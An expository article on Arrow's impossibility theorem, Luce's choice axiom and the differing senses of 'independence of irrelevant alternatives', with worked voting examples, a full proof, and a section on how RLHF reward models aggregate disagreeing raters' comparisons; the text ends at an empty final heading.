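# Arrow's impossibility theorem, Luce's choice axiom and the independence of irrelevant alternatives

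## Rankings, choices and the problem of combining them

Arrow's impossibility theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of procedures by which groups reach decisions. Kenneth Arrow, an American economist, published it in 1950. He proved that when there are three or more alternatives, no rule for combining individual rankings into a single group ranking can meet a short list of modest conditions. Luce's choice axiom comes from mathematical psychology, where R. Duncan Luce proposed it in 1959 as a condition on how the probability of choosing an option depends on the other options available. Writers in the two fields use the term "independence of irrelevant alternatives" to mean different things. The confusion has practical consequences in artificial intelligence, where developers train chatbots on the comparative judgements of many people. The usual statistical model for those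 judgements comes from Luce's field, but the people making them disagree, which is the problem Arrow studied.

### Rankings and profiles

An *alternative* is anything a person or group might choose, such as a candidate, a tax rate or a place to have dinner. Choosing one alternative rules out the others. Welfare economists often treat a whole state of society as an alternative, including who owns what and how much each person works.

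A *weak ordering* is a ranking from better to worse that permits ties. It is complete, meaning that for any two alternatives, the person finds at least one to be as good as the other, and the two tie if this holds both ways. It is also transitive, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. For example, a person who ranks tea first, with coffee and cocoa tied behind it, has a weak ordering. Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea is not a weak ordering because it violates transitivity. Three alternatives have thirteen possible weak orderings, six without ties and seven with them. Below, ABC stands for the ranking with A first, B second and C third.

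A ranking such as ABC shows that a person prefers A to B, but not how strongly. Arrow left strength out deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, and that a collective rule therefore could do nothing meaningful with information about strength.

A *profile* is a list of rankings of the same alternatives, one for each person. If Ann ranks the alternatives ABC, Ben BCA and Cal CAB, those three rankings in that order are a profile. A *social welfare function* is a rule that assigns a collective ranking to every profile it must handle. Arrow was looking for a rule that a group could adopt before anyone knew what its members would want, much as a country adopts a constitution before it knows the results of its elections. One person can rank three alternatives in 13 ways, counting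 ties, so a rule that handles every profile for three people and three alternatives must give a collective ranking for each of 2,197 profiles (13³).

The definition is easy to satisfy. A rule that always copies Ann's ranking is a social welfare function, and so is a rule that returns ABC regardless of how the members rank the options. It is harder to find a rule that responds sensibly to all the members.

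### Majority voting and Condorcet's cycle

Majority voting is the obvious way to choose between two alternatives: the one that more people prefer wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that majority rule is the only rule for two alternatives that accepts any combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both alternatives alike and responds positively to support. The last condition means that a change of votes towards an alternative never hurts it, and always breaks a tie in its favour.

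A natural way to extend the method to three or more alternatives is to vote on them two at a time. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political thinker, studied this procedure in 1785 and found that the majority preferences can form a cycle. If Ann ranks the alternatives ABC, Ben ranks them BCA and Cal ranks them CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

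| Vote | For the first | For the second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | Ann, Cal | Ben | A wins, 2 to 1 |
| B against C | Ann, Ben | Cal | B wins, 2 to 1 |
| C against A | Ben, Cal | Ann | C wins, 2 to 1 |

The group prefers A to B and B to C, so transitivity would require it to prefer A to C, but it prefers C to A. The majority preference is a cycle even though each of the three people has a transitive ranking. A social welfare function must produce a ranking for every profile in its domain, so pairwise majority voting is not a social welfare function on any domain that includes this profile.

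A committee that votes on its options in sequence will still reach an outcome, but the outcome depends on the agenda. Suppose the committee begins with A against B and puts the winner up against C. A wins the first round and C wins the second. If it begins with B against C, the final winner is A, and if it begins with C against A, the final winner is B. Whoever sets the order of the votes can produce any of the three results without changing anyone's preferences. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the 1950 paper that contains his theorem, Arrow pointed to a case of this kind in the United States Congress, where the alternatives were no federal aid to education, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

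If three voters rank three alternatives without ties, 12 of the 216 possible profiles produce a cycle, or one in eighteen. That share rises with the number of voters and of alternatives. It treats every profile as equally likely, but real opinions have more structure than that, so it shouldn't be used to predict how often cycles will occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even small systematic departures from the equal-likelihood assumption can make cycles much rarer. A rule that has to handle every profile must still handle those that produce cycles, however rare they are.

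### The Condorcet winner and the Borda count

Often one alternative, called the *Condorcet winner*, beats every other in a majority vote between the two. Some authors also count an alternative that ties with a rival, but here it has to win every contest. The profile of Ann, Ben and Cal has no Condorcet winner, because each alternative loses one of its two contests.

Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a different method, the *Borda count*, which gives each alternative points for its position in each voter's ranking. With four alternatives, first place earns three points, second two, third one and last none. The group then ranks the alternatives by their totals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has an example in which Borda's and Condorcet's methods produce different winners. Twenty-one voters rank four candidates: three rank them ABCD, five ACBD,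 seven BDCA and six CBDA.

| Candidate | First places | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Votes against D | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | – | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| B | 7 | 13 | – | 10 | 21 | 44 |
| C | 6 | 13 | 11 | – | 14 | 38 |
| D | 0 | 13 | 0 | 7 | – | 20 |

B's score by position is 21 + 18 + 5 = 44, from seven first places, nine second places and five third places. Adding B's votes in its three head-to-head contests gives the same total, 13 + 10 + 21 = 44. The totals match because each voter gives B one point for every candidate ranked below it, and B also gets that voter's head-to-head vote against each of those candidates. A voter who puts B second of four, for example, gives it two points and two head-to-head votes. Dividing 44 by 63 (21 voters times three rivals) gives B's average share of the head-to-head vote, about 70 per cent, against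 60 per cent for C. The pairwise method will be useful later, because people who compare AI answers usually see them in pairs and never write down a full ranking.

C is the Condorcet winner because it beats A, B and D one on one. B has the highest Borda score. A has the most first places and would win an ordinary election in which each voter names one candidate, but it loses to every other candidate one on one. Three respectable methods therefore pick three different winners from the same 21 rankings. Supporters of C can say that no challenger would defeat it. Supporters of B can answer that C beats B by only one vote, whereas all 21 voters put B above D and seven of them put D above C. Philosophers and political scientists still disagree about whether the size of the majorities should count.

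Since the Borda count ranks alternatives by their point totals, it can never produce a cycle. On the profile of Ann, Ben and Cal, it gives A, B and C three points each, a three-way tie. But it can reverse the order of two alternatives because a voter changed the position of a third, which violates one of Arrow's conditions.

Condorcet, Borda and their nineteenth-century successors mostly examined voting methods one at a time, looking for faults. Arrow instead listed properties that a group might want from any method and asked which methods have them all. His negative answer attracted so much attention because it also applies to voting rules that nobody has thought of yet.

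### Choices as probabilities

In Arrow's account, a rational person has a fixed ranking of all conceivable alternatives and chooses the highest-ranked option from any *menu*, the set of options on offer. Ann, whose ranking is ABC, chooses A from the menu of all three and B when A is unavailable. Arrow wanted groups to be able to choose in the same way. A group with a majority cycle can choose from each pair, but it has no best option on the full menu, because for every option there is another that a majority prefers.

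Psychologists who measured judgement in the laboratory could not start from fixed rankings, because their subjects did not behave as if they had any. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone observed that a person who repeatedly compares the same two weights, or judges which of the same two handwriting samples is better, does not always give the same answer. He proposed that the impression each item makes fluctuates around a typical value, and that the person reports whichever item makes the stronger impression at the time. The answers nearly always agree when the typical values are far apart, and vary more when they are close. The frequencies of the answers can therefore be used to place the items on a scale.

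The basic quantity in this tradition is the *choice probability*, the probability that a chooser takes a given option from a given menu. Suppose a diner offered soup or salad takes soup on 60 per cent of evenings and salad on the other 40. When the kitchen adds fish, the diner takes fish 50 per cent of the time, soup 30 per cent and salad 20 per cent. The probabilities on each menu add up to one. If the diner has a ranking, it shows only as a tendency to choose some options more often than others.

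In 1959, Luce proposed a condition that connects the menus. His axiom requires the probability of choosing soup from the larger menu to equal the probability of choosing either soup or salad from that menu (0.5) times the probability of choosing soup when only those two are offered (0.6). The product is 0.3, so this diner satisfies the axiom, though many real people do not.

So far the choice probabilities belong to one person. Thurstone also wanted to apply his method to a group in which each member judges each pair only once, and he saw that this needed a further assumption. For handwriting he thought the assumption safe "if the group is not split in some curious way", by which he meant prejudices for or against particular features of a sample. This proviso is important because the same frequency can arise in different ways. Suppose that 70 out of 100 judgements favour the first of two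 samples. The judgements might all come from one person who is unsure but leans towards the first, in which case the frequency measures how clearly that person sees a difference. They might equally come from 100 people with firm views, 70 of whom favour the first, in which case the frequency is the result of a vote.

### Reward models as statistics and as voting

This ambiguity arises in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a method for training AI systems such as chatbots. RLHF has three steps. First, people read two answers that the system has given to the same request and mark the one they think better. Second, developers use many thousands of these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a separate model that takes a request and an answer and returns a numerical score. They adjust it until the differences between its scores match the recorded judgements as closely as possible.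 For this they usually use the *Bradley–Terry model*, the two-option case of Luce's model, in which the log-odds that one answer beats another equal the difference between their scores. Two answers with equal scores then have an even chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores one point higher than another should be preferred about 73 per cent of the time. Third, the developers train the AI system by trial and error to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, commonly with a penalty for straying too far from the system's earlier behaviour.

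The second step is a statistical model of choice in Thurstone's and Luce's sense. It treats each comparison as a noisy signal of a difference in quality and estimates the qualities from how often each answer is preferred. But the comparisons come from many people, who may disagree about which answer is better, and the textbook chapter *Aggregation* begins its case for social choice theory with this fact. If seven of ten people prefer the first answer, the model scores it about 0.85 points higher, the natural logarithm of 7/3. The difference is the same whether ten hesitant judges share one standard or seven people firmly prefer the first answer and three firmly prefer the second. In the second case, the model has combined ten opinions into one score, and the AI system will learn to give the answers that the seven prefer.

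Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal apply the rankings in their profile to three answers, each judging every pair. Each answer wins half of its comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the data gives all three the same score. It fails as a statistical model, because it predicts an even chance for every pair while the data show two votes to one each time. As a voting rule, it gives a three-way tie, as the Borda count does. The people who set up the training need not have thought of it as an election. *Aggregation* points out that the result can also depend on who compares which pairs. In an election, that would be a question about who has the right to vote on what.

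Anyone asking whether a reward model respects the independence of irrelevant alternatives has to say whether they mean Arrow's condition or the one in Luce's tradition. Arrow's condition is about changes in people's rankings. It requires that the group's ordering of x and y stay the same when people change their minds only about a third alternative z. In Luce's tradition, the condition is about changes in the menu, and the odds of choosing x over y must stay the same when z is added to the options. The two conditions differ in what makes z irrelevant and in the reasons for thinking it should be irrelevant. The questions are what each condition requires, how far actual choosers and voting rules comply with it, and what follows when developers fit a model that has Luce's property to the judgements of people who disagree.

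## Arrow's theorem and its proof

Arrow's theorem concerns five conditions that a group might want its method of combining rankings to meet. Arrow proved that no method can meet all five when there are three or more alternatives, though any four can be met together. The conditions below follow the later standard form, which differs slightly from his 1950 list.

### The five conditions

Let X be the set of alternatives, and let the people be numbered from 1 to n. The notation x Rᵢ y means that person i finds x at least as good as y, and x Pᵢ y means that person i prefers x to y, so x Rᵢ y holds and y Rᵢ x does not. A profile is a list (R₁, …, Rₙ). A rule f turns each profile into a collective relation R = f(R₁, …, Rₙ), and the collective preference P is defined from R as Pᵢ is from Rᵢ.

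*Unrestricted domain* requires that f(R₁, …, Rₙ) be defined for every possible profile, meaning every list of n weak orderings of X. The set X is fixed and only people's orderings of it vary, so a rule can meet the condition even if X has only two members.

*Social ordering.* For every profile in the domain, the social preference R must be a ranking, possibly with ties, which means that it is complete and transitive. Arrow made this requirement part of the definition of a social welfare function. Listing it separately shows which steps of the proof depend on it and makes it possible to discuss rules, such as pairwise majority voting, that sometimes produce a cycle.

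*Weak Pareto* requires that if everyone prefers x to y, the group does too. In symbols, if x Pᵢ y for every i, then x P y. The condition, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, does not apply if even one person is indifferent between x and y.

*Non-dictatorship* requires that no single person's strict preferences always prevail. In symbols, there is no person k such that, for every profile in the domain and all x and y, x Pₖ y implies x P y. If a dictator in this sense is indifferent between two alternatives, other people's preferences can still determine how they are ranked.

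The definition of a dictator requires only that the outcome agree with one person's preferences, not that the person have power over it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a committee of three that votes by majority. One member, Zelig, has no opinions of his own and always adopts the ranking of whoever sits nearest to him. He and that person always form a majority, so he counts as a dictator although he only follows others. This cannot happen under an unrestricted domain, because it includes profiles where everyone else opposes him.

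*Arrow's independence* requires the collective ranking of two alternatives to depend only on how individuals rank those two. Let x and y be any two alternatives, and let (R₁, …, Rₙ) and (R₁\*, …, Rₙ\*) be any two profiles in the domain. Suppose that for every person i, x Rᵢ y holds exactly when x Rᵢ\* y does, and y Rᵢ x holds exactly when y Rᵢ\* x does. Then x R y must hold exactly when x R\* y does, and y R x exactly when y R\* x does. Arrow stated the condition in terms of choices from a set of available alternatives, but most later authors use the version for pairs.

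The encyclopedia gives two profiles that show how the condition works, with the names Ann, Ben and Cal added here:

| Person | Original profile | Altered profile | A against C in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | ABC | BAC | prefers A |
| Ben | BCA | CAB | prefers C |
| Cal | CAB | BCA | prefers C |

Only B has moved, so every voter still ranks A and C in the same order, and a rule that satisfies Arrow's independence must give A and C the same collective order in both profiles. Pairwise majority voting does so, since C beats A by two votes to one each time. The Borda count violates independence, because A and C tie with three points each in the original profile, but C leads A by three points to two in the altered one.

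### The theorem

**Arrow's theorem.** If there are finitely many people and at least three alternatives, no rule satisfies unrestricted domain, social ordering, weak Pareto, non-dictatorship and Arrow's independence.

An equivalent statement is that any rule satisfying the other four conditions has a dictator. All five are necessary for the result, because for each of them there is a rule that breaks it and meets the rest:

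| Rule | The condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Majority voting on every pair, for every profile | Social ordering |
| The same, limited to profiles where it gives a ranking | Unrestricted domain |
| The Borda count | Arrow's independence |
| Return ABC whatever people think | Weak Pareto |
| Copy Ann's ranking | Non-dictatorship |

The theorem is proved mathematically, but Arrow called its conditions value judgements that anyone could question. He thought that together they expressed citizens' sovereignty and collective rationality in a very general form.

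### From the 1950 paper to the 1963 statement

Arrow's 1950 paper and his 1951 book, *Social Choice and Individual Values*, used two conditions in place of weak Pareto. *Positive association* requires that if x rises in some people's rankings, falls in nobody's and nothing else changes, then x stays above every alternative it was already above in the group's ranking. *Non-imposition* requires that for any x and y, the group prefers x to y under at least one profile. This excludes, for example, a religious code that settles a question regardless of what people want.

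Non-imposition, positive association and independence together imply weak Pareto. Non-imposition guarantees that the group prefers x to y in some profile. If x is moved to the top of everyone's ranking in that profile, the group still prefers x to y, by positive association. Everyone now prefers x to y, so by independence the group must prefer x to y in every other profile where everyone does.

Arrow gave his 1950 proof for two people and three alternatives. He first showed that if one person prevails on a single pair whenever the two disagree about it, that person prevails on every pair and is a dictator. So without a dictator, every disagreement must produce a tie. Suppose one person ranks the alternatives xyz and the other zxy. Both prefer x to y, so the social ranking puts x above y. They disagree about y and z, which must tie, so x is also above z. But they disagree about x and z too,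 so those must tie, which contradicts x being above z.

Arrow stated that the result held for any number of people, and argued that if no rule could rank three alternatives, none could rank more. That argument had a gap, because he required the rule to handle only a sufficiently wide range of profiles, not every profile. Julian Blau published a counterexample in 1957 and wrote that the theorem was "in fact false in general". His example, as Eichinger (2009) sets it out in *“A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare” (1950)*, has four alternatives, a, b, c and d, and a group that includes someone called Glutton. People may rank a, b and c in any order, but each puts d first or last, and everyone else puts it at the opposite end from Glutton. The rule copies Glutton's order of a, b and c and places d where the others place it.

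This rule always yields a ranking and meets Arrow's 1950 conditions. Glutton is a dictator over a, b and c, which people can rank freely, but he always loses on d, so the rule has no dictator over all four alternatives.

In *A Note on the General Possibility Theorem of the Social Welfare Function*, Murakami (1961) accepted the criticism but objected that Blau's corrected theorem rested on much stronger assumptions than Arrow's, and tried to show that the fault was less serious than it appeared. In the 1963 second edition of his book, Arrow required the rule to handle every profile and replaced positive association and non-imposition with the Pareto condition.

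### Decisive groups

The proof below shows that any rule satisfying unrestricted domain, social ordering, weak Pareto and independence must have a dictator. It is close to the proof in the 1963 edition, which the textbook chapter *Arrow's impossibility result* also follows.

A group G is *decisive for x over y* if the collective ranking puts x above y whenever every member of G prefers x to y, whatever everyone else prefers. G is a *decisive group* if this is true for every x and y. By weak Pareto, the whole population is a decisive group. If one person forms a decisive group, that person is a dictator. The proof starts with the whole population and finds smaller and smaller decisive groups until it reaches a single person.

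The proof also needs a weaker notion. G is *almost decisive for x over y* if the collective ranking puts x above y whenever every member of G prefers x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. By independence, if the collective ranking puts x above y in one profile where opinion about x and y divides this way, it does so in every such profile, so one profile is enough to show that G is almost decisive.

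### Power over one pair spreads to every pair

Suppose that G is almost decisive for x over y, and let z be any third alternative. The claim is that G is decisive for x over z. Take any profile in which every member of G prefers x to z, and call it the original. The people outside G may rank x and z in any way. Now construct a new profile:

| People | Ranking in the new profile |
|---|---|
| Members of G | x, then y, then z |
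| Everyone else | y first, with x and z below it in their original order |

The argument then runs as follows.

1. The rule must handle the new profile, by *unrestricted domain*.
2. The collective ranking puts x above y, because G is almost decisive for x over y and everyone else prefers y to x.
3. It puts y above z, by *weak Pareto*, since everyone prefers y to z.
4. It therefore puts x above z, by *transitivity*.
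5. Each person compares x with z in the same way in the original profile, so x is above z there too, by *independence*.

Society ranks x above z, as the members of G do, and we have assumed nothing about how anyone else ranks those two alternatives. G is therefore decisive for x over z. The argument has replaced y, the lower alternative in the pair, with z.

A similar argument replaces the upper alternative. Take any profile in which every member of G prefers z to y, and construct this one:

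| People | Ranking in the new profile |
|---|---|
| Members of G | z, then x, then y |
| Everyone else | x last, with y and z above it in their original order |

Unrestricted domain requires the rule to produce a social ranking for this profile. That ranking puts z above x by weak Pareto, and x above y because G is almost decisive for x over y. It therefore puts z above y by transitivity. By independence, z is also ranked above y in the original profile, so G is decisive for z over y.

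A group that is decisive for a pair is also almost decisive for it, so the replacements can continue. Alternating between them covers all six ordered pairs of x, y and z:

x over y → x over z → y over z → y over x → z over x → z over y → x over y

The chain ends at x over y, where it began, but G is now fully decisive for that pair. If there are more than three alternatives, the same replacements extend the result to every other pair. For instance, replacing x with u and then y with v leads from x over y to u over v. If the two pairs share an alternative, they involve at most three alternatives, so the chain already covers them. A group that is almost decisive for a single pair is therefore a decisive group.

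This argument does not apply to Blau's example. Extending Glutton's power from a, b and c to d would require a profile in which everyone agrees on the ranking of d and some other alternative, and Blau's domain contains no such profile.

### A decisive group contains a smaller one

Now let G be a decisive group with at least two members. Divide it into two smaller groups, G₁ and G₂, each with at least one member, and consider this profile, which the rule must handle by unrestricted domain:

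| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Members of G₁ | x, then y, then z |
| Members of G₂ | z, then x, then y |
| Everyone else | y, then z, then x |

Every member of G prefers x to y, so the collective ranking puts x above y. Because the ranking is complete, it either puts z above y or puts y at least as high as z.

If z is above y in the social ranking, then G₂ has prevailed against everyone else, who all prefer y to z. By independence, G₂ is almost decisive for z over y, so by the spreading argument it is decisive.

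If y is at least as high as z, then x is above z by transitivity, because x is above y. Only the members of G₁ prefer x to z, so G₁ has prevailed against everyone else. By independence and the spreading argument, G₁ is decisive. In both cases, part of G is decisive without the rest.

With one person in each row, this is Condorcet's profile, where Ann is G₁, Cal is G₂, Ben is everyone else, and A, B and C are x, y and z. Suppose Ann and Cal are decisive together, as any two of the three are under majority voting. The group must then rank A above B. If it also ranks C above B, Cal has won alone against two. If it doesn't, transitivity requires it to rank A above C, and Ann has won alone against two. Majority voting never lets one person win against two, so it violates transitivity on this profile.

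### One person remains

By weak Pareto, the whole population is a decisive group. Any decisive group with more than one member contains a smaller decisive group. Each step to a smaller group removes at least one person, so it takes at most n − 1 steps to get from a population of n people to a decisive group with one member. That person is a dictator, which non-dictatorship forbids, so no rule can satisfy all five conditions.

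The argument also shows that, under a rule with the other four properties, for any division of the population into two camps, such as town and country or tenants and owners, one of the camps must be decisive. Its members would get their way on every pair of alternatives about which they all agree, however many people were on the other side.

Another proof, one of those in *Arrow's impossibility result*, begins with a profile in which everyone ranks a first and b last. People then move b to the top of their rankings one at a time. By weak Pareto, the social ranking must put b above a once everyone has changed, so there is a first person whose change puts b above a in the social ranking. The rest of the proof uses independence to show that this person is a dictator.

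Bonifacio (2026), in *Dictatorial profiles*, proves the theorem differently for rankings without ties. He calls a profile dictatorial if the collective ranking is the same as some person's and nobody with a different ranking could change the collective ranking alone. He first proves that a rule has a dictator if and only if every profile is dictatorial. He then shows that, under independence, any profile that is not dictatorial can be rearranged into one where the collective ranking contradicts a unanimous preference.

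### Two alternatives and infinitely many people

With only two alternatives, majority voting satisfies all five conditions if there are at least two people. It gives a result for every profile and respects unanimity. Nobody is a dictator, because if two people disagree and everyone else is indifferent, the result is a tie. Social ordering holds because a cycle needs at least three alternatives, and independence holds because there is no third alternative whose position could change. The proof doesn't work in this case because the spreading argument and the division of a decisive group both use a third alternative, z.

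The proof also needs a finite population, because a decisive group with infinitely many members can lose one person after another without ever shrinking to one. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) expresses this in terms of an *ultrafilter*, which here is a collection of groups with three properties. The collection contains exactly one of any group and its complement. If it contains a group, it also contains every larger group that includes that group. If it contains two groups, it also contains the group of people they have in common. Under Arrow's other conditions, the decisive groups form an ultrafilter. In a finite population, every ultrafilter consists of all the groups that include one particular person, who is therefore the dictator. An infinite population also has ultrafilters with no such person. As Bonifacio notes, Kirman and Sondermann showed in 1972 that a dictator need not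 exist when there are infinitely many people.

### What Arrow did not prove

Arrow proved that for any method meeting the other conditions, some preferences would lead to an inconsistent result. He did not prove that every rule fails on every profile. If Ann, Ben and Cal all rank the alternatives ABC, both majority voting and the Borda count return ABC. Majority voting fails to produce a social ordering only on some profiles, such as Condorcet's, and Arrow himself stressed that the paradox "need not occur". The theorem has no bearing on how often people hold preferences that lead to inconsistent results, which is an empirical question.

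In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, Livson and Prokopenko (2025) restate the theorem to say that any rule satisfying unrestricted domain, weak Pareto, independence and non-dictatorship produces a cycle for at least one profile. They also report a stronger result, that at least one profile, though not necessarily every profile, produces a cycle through every alternative. A cycle of three out of ten alternatives could still leave an undisputed winner among the other seven, but a cycle through all ten leaves no clear first place.

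The Borda count always produces a ranking and never contradicts a unanimous preference. Its violation of independence appears only when one compares two profiles, such as the two in the table above, where B moves in the voters' rankings and the order of A and C changes in the result. A real election supplies only one profile and the other is hypothetical, so there may be no single election that shows the violation.

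The theorem also applies only to rules whose input is a profile of rankings. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cal score two alternatives out of ten, and compare two cases:

| | Ann | Ben | Cal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Case 1: B | 9 | 9 | 10 | 28 |
| Case 2: A | 10 | 10 | 9 | 29 |
| Case 2: B | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Ann and Ben prefer A in both cases, and Cal prefers B. The profile of rankings is therefore the same, and any social welfare function must produce the same social ranking in both cases. A rule that adds up the scores ranks B above A in the first case and A above B in the second. It uses information that a ranking does not contain, so it is not a social welfare function in Arrow's sense.

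In his 1950 paper, Arrow gives his reason for leaving such rules out when he restates the theorem, beginning by excluding "interpersonal comparisons of utility". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also overlooked rules based on grades, such as "good" or "poor", which people can give without claiming to measure how strongly they feel. Amartya Sen later extended Arrow's framework to include numerical utilities, so that economists could study what different assumptions about measuring and comparing them would allow.

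## Arrow's independence condition: what it demands and whether to accept it

Arrow's independence is the least intuitive of the five conditions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds it surprising how little anyone has written to justify it. The condition compares two profiles of the same alternatives, not two menus. The Borda count violates it, and an example with four candidates also shows how a voter can take advantage of that. Three voters rank the candidates, and each ballot gives four points for first place, three for second, two for third and one for last. (This is one point more for each place than in the earlier example, which makes no difference to the order.)

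| | Original profile | Altered profile |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | ABCD | ACDB |
| Voter 2 | BACD | BACD |
| Voter 3 | BACD | BACD |
| Points for A | 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 | 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 |
| Points for B | 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 | 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 |

Voter 1 has moved B from second place to last. Voter 1 still prefers A to B, and the other two voters still prefer B to A, but the group now ranks A above B instead of B above A. All four candidates are on the ballot both times. Arrow's own illustration, a candidate who dies after polling, instead changes the set of available candidates.

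### Facts other than preferences

Arrow's independence limits which preferences may affect the group's ranking of x and y, but it allows things other than preferences to affect it too. A stronger condition, *strong neutrality*, rules this out. It requires the group to rank x and y in the same way as z and w whenever each person's preference between x and y in one profile matches their preference between z and w in the same or another profile. In symbols, suppose that for every person i, x Rᵢ y holds exactly when z Rᵢ\* w does, and y Rᵢ x exactly when w Rᵢ\* z does. Then x R y must hold exactly when z R\* w does, and y R x exactly when w R\* z does. Arrow's independence is the special case in which z is x and w is y.

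The encyclopedia shows the difference between strong neutrality and Arrow's independence with two people, Peter and Paul. In one situation Peter is very rich and Paul is very poor. In another, Paul is the rich one. The proposal in both is to take a little from Peter and give it to Paul. Each man wants more for himself, so Paul favours both transfers and Peter opposes both. Strong neutrality therefore requires the same verdict on both. Arrow's independence allows a rule to approve the first because it reduces inequality and reject the second because it increases it, since the two transfers involve different pairs of alternatives. An objection to ignoring wealth, rights or need is therefore an objection to strong neutrality, not to Arrow's independence.

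Some statements of the condition are too strong for another reason. They require the group's verdict on whether x is at least as good as y to stay the same if no individual's verdict on that question changes. Suppose x is a reform and y is the status quo. In one profile everyone prefers the reform, and in another everyone is indifferent, so everyone finds the reform at least as good in both. A cautious society might adopt the reform in the first case and keep the status quo in the second. The careless wording forbids this, but Arrow's independence does not, because people's preferences between the two have changed.

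### Observable preferences

Arrow defended the condition in the 1963 edition of his book because he wanted judgements of welfare to rest on observable behaviour. A society could ideally observe all preferences among the alternatives available to it, he wrote, but it could not observe preferences among infeasible alternatives, and so should not use those preferences.

This argument supports less than Arrow needed. If it succeeds, a society should ignore preferences about options outside its feasible set. Arrow's independence condition also requires the society to ignore preferences about other feasible options when it compares any two. The encyclopedia cites Hansson (1973), *The independence condition in the theory of social choice*, for this reply. In the Borda example, voter 1's opinion of C and D is on the ballot, where anyone can observe it.

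Gerry Mackie made a similar point in 2003 about the 2000 American presidential election, in which George W. Bush, Al Gore and Ralph Nader all ran. Whether the public preferred Gore to Bush should not depend on what voters thought of a non-candidate such as Abraham Lincoln. But Arrow's independence condition also excludes what they thought of Nader, even though he was running. Mackie argued that using the word "irrelevant" for both cases makes the condition look more reasonable than it is.

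The example shows that the condition's name is misleading, but a rule that uses opinions about Nader may still use them badly. Under plurality voting, which counts only first places, a voter who moves Nader from last place to first takes a vote away from Gore or Bush without changing their mind about either.

### Vote splitting

The economist Eric Maskin considers the prevention of such effects a compelling reason for independence. Maskin (2024), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, gives an invented example with three candidates from the 2016 Republican primaries:

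| Share of voters | Original profile | Altered profile |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump, Kasich, Rubio | Trump, Kasich, Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio, Kasich, Trump | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |
| 35% | Kasich, Trump, Rubio | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |

Under plurality voting, Trump wins in the original profile with 40 per cent of the vote, although 60 per cent of voters prefer Kasich to him. Rubio splits the vote against Trump. In the altered profile, Kasich wins with 60 per cent. No voter has changed their ranking of Kasich relative to Trump, so plurality voting violates independence.

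Almost any sensible rule puts Kasich above Trump in the altered profile, where 60 per cent of voters rank Kasich first and the rest rank him second. A rule that also satisfies independence must put Kasich above Trump in the original profile too, so Rubio's candidacy can no longer make Kasich lose to Trump. Maskin accepts this argument but denies that preventing vote splitting requires the whole of Arrow's condition.

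### Strategic voting

Another defence of independence is that voting rules that violate it can reward dishonesty. Suppose the original profile in the Borda example gives the voters' true preferences. B beats A by 11 points to 10. If voter 1 submits ACDB instead, A wins, which voter 1 prefers. This works only if the others don't do the same. If voters 2 and 3 also move A to the bottom and submit BCDA, B and C tie for first place with nine points each, and A has six. C, whom all three voters really rank third, might then win. Borda is said to have replied to this kind of objection that his scheme was intended for honest people.

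The political scientist Iain McLean argued in 2003 that voting methods ought to satisfy independence because without it there is "gross manipulability". His argument draws on a result that Allan Gibbard published in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite published independently in 1975.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any rule that selects a single winner from every profile of rankings and allows at least three alternatives to win. Under such a rule, either the winner is always the same voter's favourite among the alternatives that can win, or in some profile a voter can get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

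One way to prove the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is to turn a voting rule that nobody can manipulate into a social welfare function and then apply Arrow's theorem. To compare x with y, move both to the top of everyone's ranking, keep each person's order of the two, and see which one the rule selects. Assume the rule never selects an alternative if everyone prefers some other one, so the winner must be x or y. Now let one voter rearrange the alternatives below those two. If this changed the winner, the voter would prefer one of the two results, and could get it by lying whenever their true ranking produced the other. Since nobody can gain by lying, the winner stays the same. The comparison of x and y therefore depends only on how people rank x and y, which is Arrow's independence condition. The resulting social welfare function also meets Arrow's other requirements, so it has a dictator.

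The proof shows that a rule immune to manipulation leads to a ranking that satisfies independence, but not that a rule satisfying independence is immune to manipulation. For example, a rule that always reverses Ann's ranking satisfies independence, yet Ann can get her way by submitting her ranking in reverse. Nor can anyone use the theorem to recommend an acceptable rule that satisfies independence on every profile, because Arrow proved that none exists. McLean's argument is left with only the claim that some violations of independence make manipulation easier or more frequent than others do. That claim needs evidence about how people vote, which neither theorem provides.

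Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, goes further and argues that strategic voting undermines the practice of judging voting rules by conditions such as independence. These conditions describe how a rule treats sincere rankings. If voters act strategically, their votes on one pair may depend on their opinion of a third alternative, even under a rule that satisfies independence. For example, the committee of Ann, Ben and Cal votes on A against B, then on the winner against C. Sincere voting leads to C, Ann's worst result. If Ann votes for B in the first round, B wins both rounds. She votes for B over A because of her opinion of C, although a majority vote on A and B takes no account of C.

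Lehtinen also denies that strategic voting is bad. In his models, the candidate with the highest total utility wins more often when people vote strategically, under every commonly used rule he had studied. Candidates with broad support attract more strategic votes than candidates with passionate supporters and many enemies. This defends strategic voting only if total utility is the right standard, which Arrow did not accept.

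### Should the group's rankings match across profiles?

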